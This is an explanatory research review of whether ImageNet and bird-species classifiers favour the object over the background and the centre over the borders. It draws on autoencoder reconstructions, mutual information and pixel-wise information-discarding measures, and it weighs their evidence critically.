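# Do image classifiers rely more on the object than the background, and on the centre than the borders? Evidence from reconstructing their input

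## The three hypotheses and the terms needed to test them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label for what it shows. This report concerns convolutional classifiers, which learn the task from large collections of labelled images. The best known, ImageNet, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical model accepts an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. All of these numbers enter the calculation, but researchers who have tried to measure how much each one matters to the label disagree.

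In a photograph of a jay on a leafy branch, a classifier can use both the bird and the leaves as evidence for the label "jay". Leaves appear more often in photographs of jays than in photographs of trucks, and training for correct labels does not penalise using that evidence. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) reports that a network for telling bird species apart discards much of the information in the background. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the pixels sufficient for a label in ImageNet photographs often lie at the border of the frame. Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things.

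### From pixels to labels and back

A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's numbers, called weights, by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. This produces a map of where a simple pattern, such as an edge or a patch of blue, occurs. Later layers do the same to the maps that earlier layers produce. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two window, and the last layer turns what remains into one score per class. The values computed between the image and the scores are the network's features. Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018), in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, point out that a convolution covers the whole image as long as its step is no larger than the kernel's width. So every pixel of the jay photograph enters the network, including the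 leaves, but the weights and the pooling determine how much of that information reaches later layers.

The weights are the adjustable numbers in the kernels and the other layers. Training sets them using gradients. The gradient of the error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculation can continue back to the pixels, where it gives the sensitivity of the error to each pixel value. After training, a researcher can freeze the weights so that they no longer change. Gradients still pass through the frozen classifier, so it can be used to train another network placed in front of it.

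Palacio and colleagues used an autoencoder as that other network. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Ordinary training minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Palacio and colleagues first trained an autoencoder this way until its reconstructions were nearly perfect. They then fed its output to a frozen classifier and trained only the decoder further, this time to reduce the classifier's error. The result is a classifier-tuned autoencoder. Its training rewards the decoder for rebuilding whatever helps the classifier, but not directly for rebuilding the rest, so comparing its output with the original photograph should reveal something about what the classifier takes in.

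### The three hypotheses

Palacio Bustamante (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Models for Computer Vision*, a doctoral thesis, asked three things of such reconstructions.

1. Is all the available information equally useful to the classifier? If it is, tuning the decoder should make no major difference, and the jay photograph should come out looking much the same before and after.
2. Does the classifier separate information by meaning? If it does, the reconstruction should preserve the foreground better than the background: a crisp jay among degraded leaves.
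3. Does the centre matter more than the borders? Here the reconstruction should be most faithful in the middle of the frame, whatever happens to be there. The thesis gives a reason to expect this, which is that image collections have a well-known centre bias: the content that settles the label tends to sit in the middle.

Palacio Bustamante rejected all three hypotheses. Rejecting the first does not by itself settle the other two, because a decoder could corrupt every fourth pixel across the whole frame, losing much of the information without favouring any region. The second and third are easy to confuse because they predict almost the same reconstruction when the jay is in the middle of the photograph. They can be distinguished only when the jay is near the edge, where the second predicts that the reconstruction preserves the bird and the third predicts that it preserves the leaves in the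 middle.

Testing the second hypothesis requires a rule for which pixels count as foreground. An object mask marks the pixels that belong to the labelled object. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object. It is much quicker to draw than a mask but less exact, since a box around a jay with its tail stuck out also includes branch and leaves. The background is every pixel outside the mask or box.

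### Entropy and mutual information

"Information" has a technical meaning in most of this work. The entropy of a quantity measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

in bits. A pixel that is black or white with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is always black has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

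$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the two values occur together. The fraction compares this probability with what it would be if the values were independent.

Suppose half of an image's pixels are black and half are white, and a reconstruction gets 90% of them right, with its errors split evenly between the two colours. The joint probabilities are then as follows.

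| | Rebuilt black | Rebuilt white |
|---|---|---|
| Original black | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Original white | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each colour has probability 0.5 in both images, so the denominator is 0.25 in every cell. The two matching cells together contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.76 bits, and the two mismatched cells together contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.23 bits, which gives a total of about 0.53 bits. Choosing each pixel by coin toss would score 0 bits. A perfect copy would score 1 bit, so getting 90% of the pixels right preserves only about half of the information.

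A photographic negative of the original would also score a full bit, because each pixel, though wrong, predicts the original exactly. Mutual information measures predictability and does not penalise a uniform shift in brightness, which Palacio Bustamante counts as an advantage.

The upper limit of raw mutual information varies between images, so researchers often normalise it. Palacio and colleagues describe their measure as bounded and cite a version by Strehl and Ghosh, which divides the mutual information by the square root of the product of the two entropies. In the example, both entropies are 1 bit, so the normalised value is also 0.53. The formula that the thesis labels "normalized mutual information" has no dividing term. Neither version uses labels. A jay's beak may cover a few hundred of some 50,000 pixels, so a reconstruction could lose it entirely with hardly any effect on the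 score.

### Five meanings of "rely on"

To claim that a classifier relies on the bird more than on the leaves is to claim one of at least five things.

The weakest claim is that the information is *retained*, meaning that it is still present in a reconstruction or in some internal feature, whether or not it affects the prediction. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an extreme case, a convolutional network designed so that its input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer. It classifies ImageNet as accurately as conventional networks with a similar number of layers. That layer retains every pixel of both the jay and the leaves, so retention there cannot show which of them the network relies on more.

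Information is *recoverable* if a decoder can rebuild it from a feature, even if the pixels in question weren't used to compute that feature. *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network may leave out one pixel of plain sky and a decoder can still fill it in from the pixels around it. In the paper's toy example of the reverse, a feature is the sum of all the pixel values, so every pixel contributes to it, but a decoder can't rebuild any of them.

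Information is *used* if changing it changes the prediction. To find out whether a classifier uses the leaves, one would replace them with water and see whether the score for "jay" changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this distinction for neural networks in general. Being able to read a variable out of a network doesn't show that the variable enters the computation, so the usual test is to remove or alter it and see what happens downstream. Information can also be used without being easy to read out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in vision transformers (a non-convolutional type of image network) on a counting task. In the final layer, the count was easily readable from the features at the objects' positions, yet swapping those features no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, swapping them flipped the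 answer even though little of the count was readable there.

A region is *sufficient* if it yields the prediction on its own. Carter and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient sets of pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They replaced all other pixels with the average value over the dataset and required at least 99% confidence in the original label. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, which is about fifty scattered dots that look meaningless to a person. Whether a region counts as sufficient depends on what replaces the rest of the image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), for example, blurs the rest, and accepts a set of image patches as sufficient if the score stays above 90% of its original value. Sufficiency also depends on the model. One network in the study by Carter and colleagues classified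 its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on the same subsets.

A region is *necessary* if the prediction fails without it. Sufficient regions are often unnecessary, because photographs contain redundant evidence. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) looks for several non-overlapping sets of pixels in one image, each sufficient alone. The jay's head might be one such set and its barred blue wing another. If either is covered, the classifier can still return "jay" from the other, so neither is necessary, though the prediction changes once all the sets are covered. A different classifier might return "jay" only when both head and wing are visible, making each necessary but neither sufficient. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines these combinations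 of sufficiency and necessity for a fixed, trained model. Its "regions" are sets of possible inputs rather than areas of a photograph, but the same two tests apply to areas. Showing the classifier only the region tests sufficiency, and showing it everything except the region tests necessity.

Much of the disagreement about foreground and background comes from switching between these meanings. The autoencoder experiments measure what a reconstruction retains. Ma and colleagues measure how much of each pixel goes into computing a feature and, separately, how much of the pixel a decoder can recover from the feature. Neither measure directly tests the final label. Carter and colleagues test sufficiency. Palacio Bustamante switches meanings within one sentence, writing that when a reconstruction shares a lot of information with its original, most of the input has been preserved, "and therefore,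 it is necessary for the classifier". This does not follow, because a decoder that started out rebuilding the leaves faithfully may go on doing so only because nothing in its further training pushed it to stop.

### Allowing for region size

Whichever meaning is used, a comparison between regions has to account for their areas. Slides that Ma and colleagues prepared for a later version of their work illustrate how information is lost inside a network, using three pairs of figures for the share of pixel information in use. The results below apply those figures to the jay photograph, where the background covers 80% of the frame.

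| Share of each foreground pixel's information in use | Share of each background pixel's information in use | Background's part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 60% | 35% | 70% |
| 40% | 12% | 55% |

In the last row, a pixel on the bird counts for more than three times as much as a pixel in the leaves. The leaves still supply over half of the total in use, because 12% of 80 is 9.6 and 40% of 20 is only 8. The classifier therefore appears to rely mostly on the background if we compare totals, but much more on the object if we compare averages per pixel.

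Spatial preference, in the sense that matters for the second and third hypotheses, is the per-pixel comparison. The published paper, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2022), builds the correction into a measure called concentration. Let n be the number of pixels in the image, Λ the set of pixels inside the object's mask or bounding box, |Λ| their number, and Hᵢ the information discarded from pixel i. Then

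$$\text{concentration} = \frac{1}{n-|\Lambda|}\sum_{i\notin\Lambda} H_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{i\in\Lambda} H_i$$

which is the average loss in the background minus the average loss in the foreground. A positive value means that the network discards more from a typical background pixel than from a typical pixel on the object, however large the background is.

Even with averaging, the table treats all pixels as equally informative at the start. A patch of plain sky holds less information than a patch of feathers of the same size, so a low figure for the sky may partly reflect that difference. The centre and the borders need the same correction for area as the object and its background, because a central rectangle half as wide and half as high as the frame covers only a quarter of it. Tests that cover part of an image must also account for area, because hiding 80% of a photograph does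 more damage than hiding 20%, almost regardless of what was in it. A fair control hides or keeps an equal area chosen at random. Carter and colleagues ran such a control and found that their selected 5% of pixels predicted the label far better than a random 5% did.

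## The view that classifiers favour no region of the image

The case against any regional preference rests on a single experiment. Palacio and colleagues ran it in 2018 to find out how much of an image different classifiers take in, and did not examine whether classifiers favour the object or the centre. Palacio Bustamante used the reconstructions from that experiment to examine both questions in his 2023 thesis, but only as a side issue. The chapter is about a network's "effective capacity", meaning how much it can represent after training, which may be far less than its size would allow. A network can't represent information that never reaches it, so he set out to measure how much of the input a classifier can do without.

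### Training the autoencoder

The autoencoder is a SegNet, a network designed for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of an image to a class. Its encoder has the thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16, one of the classifiers in the experiment, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse order. Pooling layers in the encoder shrink the image in steps to one thirty-second of its input size. Each pooling layer also records the position of the largest value in each window, and the decoder puts values back at those positions when it enlarges the maps. This helps a SegNet reproduce edges to the exact pixel.

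Palacio and colleagues trained the network on YFCC100m, a collection of about 99 million photographs from Flickr. They removed placeholders for deleted pictures and other files that weren't photographs, then trained the network on each of the remaining 92.1 million once.

The final mean squared error was 7.77 × 10⁻⁴, and 8.05 × 10⁻⁴ on photographs from ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the square root of either is about 0.028, a typical error of about 7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is still hard to see in a photograph. Palacio Bustamante compares the error to an image in which 80% of the values are perfect and the rest are off by one brightness step, but that would be right for an average absolute error, not a squared one.

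The second stage is the tuning against a frozen classifier. Write E for the encoder, D for the decoder and f for the classifier, with weights ψ, φ and θ. For a photograph x the combined network computes f(D(E(x))), and the tuning solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log f_\theta\big(D_\phi(E_\psi(x_n))\big)_{y_n}$$

where yₙ is the correct label of photograph xₙ and the subscript picks out the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Only φ changes, and the squared error has dropped out of the objective altogether. The untouched encoder goes on passing along nearly everything in the photograph. Palacio and colleagues also tried adjusting the encoder, alone or together with the decoder, and got the best results from the decoder alone.

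They repeated this stage for five classifiers, using ImageNet's training photographs each time. AlexNet (2012), VGG16 (2014), Inception v3 and ResNet-50 (both 2015) came already trained from a public software library. The fifth, LeNet, is a much smaller design from 1998 that they enlarged to accept ImageNet photographs and included as a lower bound. The five resulting decoders had the same structure, encoder and starting weights, so any difference between their outputs must come from the second stage.

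### Accuracy before and after tuning

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for which the classifier's top-scoring label was correct.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Untuned autoencoder | Tuned autoencoder | Tuned minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 32.30 | 31.08 | 34.85 | +2.55 |
| AlexNet | 54.96 | 51.89 | 56.13 | +1.17 |
| VGG16 | 71.35 | 67.59 | 71.65 | +0.30 |
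| ResNet-50 | 74.02 | 71.19 | 74.94 | +0.92 |
| Inception v3 | 77.12 | 74.42 | 76.71 | −0.41 |

The untuned autoencoder lowers every classifier's accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, so its small errors remove something that the classifiers use. After tuning, four of the five classifiers do slightly better than on the original photographs, while Inception v3 classifies about 200 fewer of the 50,000 correctly. The tuned reconstructions are therefore sufficient in the sense of the previous section, because the classifiers do about as well without whatever the decoder discarded.

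Palacio Bustamante attributes the gains above the original accuracy to the decoder filtering out noise. Some evidence supports this. When Palacio and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the photographs, the tuned autoencoders made all five classifiers more resistant to it, while the untuned one made them less resistant. At a moderate noise level, AlexNet on its own dropped below LeNet, but with its tuned autoencoder in front it stayed above LeNet's score.

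But the decoder is also a thirteen-layer network that has now been trained on labelled photographs. The Vitalab website's 2018 summary of the paper by Palacio and colleagues attributes most of the improvement in accuracy and noise resistance to these extra parameters. In a blog post about the paper, Palacio and colleagues agree that the decoder is responsible for the gain, but say the paper's conclusions require only that accuracy did not fall. They argue that this guarantees the remaining signal is as useful as the original.

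That reply is fair about sufficiency, but it makes the reconstructions harder to read as pictures of what the classifier takes from a photograph. LeNet gained the most, and it also had the most to gain from thirteen trained layers in front of it. The decoder may have made the object easier to recognise in LeNet's reconstructions, for instance by making an edge sharper than it was in the photograph.

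### What the reconstructions look like

Each tuned decoder changed the whole image in its own way. AlexNet's reconstructions have a pink hue, and ResNet-50's have compressed brightness, with dark areas lighter and bright areas darker. Both have a checkerboard pattern across the entire frame. Inception v3's reconstructions have the same compressed brightness and lose most of their blue, which leaves a yellow-brown tint. VGG16's are the closest to the original. The pattern is faint or absent in Inception v3's and VGG16's reconstructions.

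The checkerboards matter because they repeat across images. If ResNet-50's decoder gives a pixel near the top left corner a certain value in a photograph of a jay, it tends to give the pixel at that position the same value in a photograph of a truck. Palacio and colleagues argue that such a pixel can't help to tell a jay from a truck because it looks the same in both. The shape and colour of the pattern don't matter to the argument. Palacio described the decoder as "throwing away information at fixed pixel positions, regardless of the input sample" in *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacs explain this?*, a discussion thread on the fast.ai forum.

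### Measuring the loss

To quantify these impressions, Palacio and colleagues computed the normalised mutual information (nMI) of two kinds of image pair, treating each photograph as its own class regardless of its ImageNet label. The in-class nMI compares a photograph with its own reconstruction and should be high if the decoder has preserved the photograph. They averaged it over all 50,000 validation photographs. The between-class nMI compares the reconstructions of two different photographs, over 25,000 random pairs. The pixels of two unrelated pictures should share almost no information, so a high value means that the decoder is adding something constant.

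Suppose, for example, that every photograph consists of equal numbers of black and white pixels, and that a decoder copies three quarters of the pixels correctly but paints the rest magenta, always at the same positions. The in-class nMI, in Strehl and Ghosh's version, then falls from 1 to 0.60. The between-class nMI of two unrelated photographs rises from 0 to 0.52, because the magenta pixels are at the same positions in both reconstructions.

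In the experiment, the untuned autoencoder had the highest in-class nMI, followed in order by those tuned for VGG16, Inception v3, LeNet, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Between-class nMI was clearly raised for AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had the strongest checkerboards, and lower for VGG16 and Inception v3. The measurements therefore confirm the visual impression that tuning for AlexNet or ResNet-50 replaces part of every photograph with a fixed pattern, while tuning for VGG16 mostly doesn't.

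The scores are much less informative as absolute quantities. Both publications give them only in a chart, whose axis is labelled from 0.1 to 0.4. An exact copy would score 1, so even the untuned autoencoder, whose errors are barely visible, seems to fall far short. A likely reason is that an error of a few brightness steps is enough to spoil the prediction of exact pixel values. Palacio suggested in *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacs explain this?* that for some networks the checkerboard had replaced as much information as remained from the original. Similar scores don't establish this. In the magenta example, the two scores are close, at 0.60 and 0.52, even though three quarters of the pixels are intact.

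Palacio Bustamante treats what survives in the reconstruction as an upper bound on the information that the classifier uses. One part of this is a theorem, the data processing inequality: no calculation on a reconstruction can recover information about the photograph that the reconstruction has lost. With x for the photograph and x̂ for its reconstruction,

$$I(x;\,f(\hat{x})) \le I(x;\,\hat{x})$$

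The bound applies to the classifier when its input is the reconstruction x̂. Normally its input is the photograph x, and it may well use details there that it doesn't need. For example, if the jay's head and wing are each enough to classify the image, a decoder could delete one of them without lowering the accuracy.

### Giving one classifier another's reconstructions

Two classifiers might discard equal amounts of a photograph and still depend on different parts of it. To test this, Palacio and colleagues gave each classifier the reconstructions tuned for each of the others. The table below shows the percentage of images labelled correctly, with rows for the classifier the decoder was tuned for and columns for the classifier that labelled the images.

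| Images | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 32.3 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| Tuned for LeNet | 34.8 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Tuned for AlexNet | 2.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 53.8 |
| Tuned for VGG16 | 29.3 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 7.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Tuned for Inception v3 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 76.7 |

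The results are lopsided. ResNet-50 labels 73.0% of VGG16's images correctly, a percentage point below its score on the original photographs. VGG16 labels 7.1% of ResNet-50's images correctly, a tenth of its usual score. Inception v3 does well on ResNet-50's images (72.5%), but ResNet-50 does badly on Inception v3's (45.4%), even though Inception v3's images have the higher in-class nMI. In *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, Palacio interprets these results to mean that the amount of information a decoder preserves does not determine how widely other networks can use it.

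To compare the cells, Palacio and colleagues divide each accuracy by the accuracy of the weaker of the two classifiers involved. For images tuned for classifier i and labelled by classifier j,

$$\text{ratio}(i \to j) = \frac{\text{acc}(f_j \text{ on images tuned for } i)}{\min\big(\text{acc}(f_i),\,\text{acc}(f_j)\big)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that j does as well as the weaker classifier of the pair does alone. They then choose a threshold, count every ratio above it as a success, and use formal concept analysis to arrange the classifiers in a hierarchy. The table alone shows the outcome at a threshold of 0.2. All five classifiers pass on the images tuned for VGG16 and for Inception v3, four pass on those for LeNet, three on those for ResNet-50, and only two on those for AlexNet.

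This is nearly the same order as in-class nMI gave, which is some reassurance that neither measure is arbitrary. However, both could reflect how strange the images have become. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may fail to recognise a pink jay behind a regular grid, even if all the bird's detail is preserved. This could well explain the result for Inception v3's images. A uniform tint, like a photographic negative, lowers nMI only slightly, but it could easily mislead a network trained on natural colours.

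Palacio Bustamante also concludes that VGG16 has less effective capacity than ResNet-50 and Inception v3, because both score higher than VGG16 on VGG16's images. But both also score higher than VGG16 on ordinary photographs, and by a wider margin, so the cross-feeding result adds little to that comparison.

### Does ResNet-50 use a tenth of its input?

Palacio and colleagues write that a high-performing network such as ResNet may rely on a tenth of its input or even less. This is the paper's best-known number and its weakest. It is VGG16's ratio on ResNet-50's images, which compares two accuracies (7.1 divided by 71.4), so it does not measure the share of pixels, or of information in bits, that the network uses.

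Inferring the claim from this ratio takes two steps. The first assumes that VGG16 fails because ResNet-50's reconstructions hold only a tenth of the signal VGG16 needs. The second assumes that this tenth is the share of its input that ResNet-50 uses. If both steps were sound, the ratio should be similar for other classifiers. But on the same reconstructions, it is about 5% for LeNet, 10% for VGG16, 90% for AlexNet and 98% for Inception v3, relative to accuracy on original photographs. ResNet-50 can't be using all of these shares of its input.

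The same reasoning gives an even odder result for AlexNet's images. VGG16 classifies 1.0% of them correctly, so AlexNet would be using less than 2% of its input, yet Inception v3 classifies 53.8% correctly, almost AlexNet's own score. The ratios are better evidence of which classifiers tolerate which distortions than of how much of a photograph a network uses. The thesis more carefully refers to "just a fraction of the information".

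Palacio and colleagues cite outside support for a milder version of the claim, that AlexNet takes in less than the other networks. Bau and colleagues had given AlexNet's last convolutional layer four and then eight times as many kernels, which hardly changed its accuracy. Bau's group suggested that the network had exhausted its capacity, whereas Palacio's group suggests that the layer had run out of input signal because the earlier layers had already discarded so much. The explanation from Palacio's group fits the checkerboards well, but the widening experiment didn't test it, and the other explanation fits the same result.

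### From the patterns to the three answers

Palacio Bustamante revisits his three hypotheses after obtaining the reconstructions and nMI scores, but before the cross-feeding test. He first rejects the idea that all information is equally useful, saying that this is "clearly not the case". Accuracy held up although the decoders had filtered out a good portion of each image, so some of the information must have been irrelevant to the classifier. This argument is convincing for AlexNet and ResNet-50, because the patterns are strong, the between-class nMI confirms them, and neither network lost any accuracy.

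His answer on objects and backgrounds depends on where the patterns occur. The between-class nMI shows that the alterations are "to some degree, constant across images", wherever the subject and the background are. If a classifier needed the jay and not the leaves, the altered pixels would follow the outline of the bird. Because birds, trucks and teapots appear in different places and sizes, the alterations would then differ between photographs, and two random reconstructions would have little in common. He therefore concludes that the information is not semantically discernible for the network "at this stage".

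The experiment concerns only the image as it enters the classifier. A network could take evenly spaced samples from the whole photograph at its first layer and still give more weight to the bird ten layers later. The conclusion is therefore compatible with a preference for objects that develops inside the network, which is where studies have reported one.

He reasons the same way about the centre and the borders. If centre bias had made a classifier depend on the middle of the image, the decoder could have neglected the edges, and the checkerboards would be dense around the border and thin out towards the centre. Instead, the grid has the same spacing across the whole image, and he infers from this "constant positioning" that there is no preference for the middle. In support, an appendix shows enlarged crops from several areas of a single image for every tuned decoder except LeNet's.

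The evidence for these two answers is weaker than for the first. He did not use object masks or bounding boxes, and he did not compute the nMI separately for the centre and the border, although the reconstructions would have allowed both. His scores cover the whole image and would be the same if all the constant pixels lay along one edge. The only other evidence is the regularity of the grids, which *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* attributes, in other image-producing networks, to the way their layers overlap. For VGG16 and Inception v3, there is hardly any grid to use as evidence.

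In the 2018 paper, Palacio and colleagues describe the pattern of relevant signal in their reconstructions as "general, distributed" and say that it does not depend on the content of a particular image. This is close to the claim that classifiers favour no region of the image, but the paper does not go that far. Only the thesis makes a claim about objects and centres. It reports no new experiment to support that claim and does not mention it again in the concluding chapter.

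### Newer classifiers

All five classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. The most recent date from 2015, and the best scored 77% on ImageNet, which later networks surpassed long ago. Many later networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all the patches from the first layer, so a result about convolutional grids might not apply to them.

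Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018), puts the same kind of tuned autoencoder in front of a classifier to protect it from adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to cause a wrong label. The decoder is meant to reset the pixels that the attacker altered. The thesis version of this work again uses ResNet-50 and Inception v3, but it tests whether the defence works, not which regions of the image the classifiers favour.

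Other researchers have reconstructed images from a classifier's internal features instead of training a decoder placed in front of it. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, tried to recover the input from successive layers of convolutional classifiers and found that deeper layers represent it less accurately, because many different images produce nearly the same features there. Training on classification made the representation of the input clearer in early layers but not in late ones. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) trains a decoder on one layer of a classifier and compares its output with that of an ordinary autoencoder, so that any difference shows what the classifier has lost. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) also reconstructs images from features, but for transformers. These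 methods measure what information a layer retains, whereas Palacio's measured how much of an image could be lost before it reached the classifier. The five networks from 2018 are still the only evidence on that question.

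## The view that classifiers keep the object and discard the background

Most of the evidence that classifiers favour the object comes from measurements of how strongly each pixel affects the features in successive layers of the network. Much of this work is by one group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which developed a measure called strict information discarding (SID) and used it to compare many networks.

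### Adding noise until the feature changes

If a layer makes little use of a pixel, changing that pixel should have little effect on the layer's feature. To measure this, Ma and colleagues add random, normally distributed noise to every pixel of a photograph x, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each pixel i. They look for the most noise that leaves the feature f = h(x) nearly unchanged. If they can add a lot of noise to a pixel in the leaves behind a jay, the layer has discarded most of that pixel's information.

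The entropy of normally distributed noise depends only on its standard deviation. Because the noise in each pixel is independent, the entropy of the whole image is a sum over pixels:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i, \qquad H_i = \log \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)$$

Hᵢ is the SID of pixel i. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the constant is about 1.42. Ma and colleagues call the same quantity computational information discarding in the version they published in 2022.

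To find the values of σ, they minimise the following loss by gradient descent:

$$L(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h(x+\sigma\circ\delta)-f\rVert^2\Big] \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

Here δ is standard normal noise, and the circle means each pixel's noise is multiplied by its own σᵢ. The first term is the average squared change in the feature, which pushes the noise down. The second term rewards entropy, which pushes the noise up, and λ sets the balance between them. The divisor δ_f² is the change that a small, equal amount of noise in every pixel would cause. It puts layers with large and small feature values on the same scale. Ma and colleagues tested this by dividing the weights of one VGG-16 layer by four and multiplying those of the next layer by four, which leaves the output unchanged. The magnitudes of gradient-based importance maps changed, but SID did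 not.

They adjust λ until the feature has changed by a fixed amount, the same for every layer after scaling. In the published version, this is roughly the change that noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 in every pixel would cause. With so little noise, the feature responds almost in proportion to it, and the minimum has a simple form. If sᵢ is the size of the change in the feature per unit change in pixel i, then

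$$\sigma_i = \frac{\delta_f\sqrt{\lambda/2}}{s_i}$$

If the feature is twice as sensitive to a pixel, that pixel tolerates half as much noise. SID is therefore close to a gradient measurement on a reversed logarithmic scale. It describes how a layer responds to slight disturbances. A large change, such as replacing all the leaves with water, could have a quite different effect.

Suppose every background pixel in the jay photograph tolerates noise of 0.08 and every pixel on the bird 0.02. Their SID values are log 0.08 + 1.419 = −1.107 and log 0.02 + 1.419 = −2.493. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the difference matters here. Concentration, the average SID of the background minus that of the foreground, is log 4, or about 1.39 nats (exactly 2 bits). The layer is about four times as sensitive to a pixel on the bird as to one in the leaves. Tolerances of 0.04 and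 0.01 would give the same concentration, but the layer would be using more of both regions.

Ma and colleagues also measure reconstruction uncertainty (RU). They train a decoder to rebuild the photograph from a layer's feature, then add noise to the photograph and record how far each rebuilt pixel x̂ᵢ strays from the original:

$$\hat{H}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)$$

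They choose the noise that makes the total RU as large as possible, under the same limit on the change in the feature. Edges had lower RU than colours and textures, and using a decoder with eight blocks of layers instead of six made little difference. RU reflects what a decoder can recover, which may include pixels that the layer does not use, so the case for an object preference depends on SID.

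### From early to late layers in bird classifiers

Ma and colleagues computed concentration for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 after training them on CUB200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Compared with AlexNet, the VGG networks focused more on the background in their low layers and more on the bird in their high layers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the VGG networks first gather a wide range of features and later narrow them down. Palacio Bustamante's method examines only the input, so it could miss a preference that develops this late. Concentration changed sharply in the last few layers, which are fully connected, meaning that each output depends on every value in the previous layer. Both versions of the paper show concentration only as curves, so the size of the preference is hard to determine.

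The bird experiment also tests only the background close to the bird. For the concentration measurements, Ma and colleagues cropped each photograph to 1.5 times the width and height of the bird's bounding box. The box fills 44% of the crop, with a margin on each side equal to a quarter of the bird's width or height. A crop of a jay shows the leaves right beside it but not the rest of the tree or the sky. The networks also trained on crops, so they could not learn from the wider scene.

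Cropping also puts nearly every bird in the middle, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for objects from a preference for the centre. The convolutions themselves may add to the effect. A three-by-three kernel with the usual padding covers an interior pixel from nine positions but a corner pixel from only four, so features tend to be less sensitive to the corners even before training.

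In another test, Ma and colleagues used uncropped bird photographs and measured how many of the pixels with the lowest SID fell inside the bird's bounding box. The score was 0.493 for ResNet-50 and 0.578 for VGG-16, compared with 0.355 and 0.507 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that builds importance maps from gradients. They do not give the score for a random map, which depends on how much of each photograph the box covers.

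They also removed the pixels that SID ranked as least important, a few at a time, from the input to an AlexNet trained on birds. Accuracy fell more slowly than when they used the rankings of four other methods. This is better evidence that SID tracks what the classifier uses, because it measures whether the classifier still predicts the right label and doesn't involve a box.

Concentration also tends to be higher in more accurate networks, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that it measures efficient processing. But when they damaged VGG-16 and VGG-19 by replacing one convolutional layer with a layer of only four kernels, the networks discarded much more information and their concentration rose slightly. Ma and colleagues explain that a network with so little capacity keeps fewer and simpler features, and drops the background earlier. A strong preference for the object can therefore result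 from limited capacity.

Another of their results complicates the idea that layers discard whatever the label doesn't require. They trained autoencoders built from ResNets to reproduce images, a task in which every pixel matters, and total SID rose from layer to layer much as it did in classifiers. Total SID is therefore poor evidence that layers discard information because it is irrelevant to the label, and the evidence has to come from comparing regions.

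### Counting knowledge points

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, used SID to study knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the features of another (the teacher). They compared students with networks of the same design that had learned from labelled photographs alone. Their tables are the largest set of published figures on how much of the object and the background these networks keep.

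They divide each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and find one noise level per cell. A cell counts as a visual concept, or "knowledge point" in the group's later work, if its SID is lower than the background average by more than a threshold b:

$$\bar{H}_{\text{background}} - H_i > b$$

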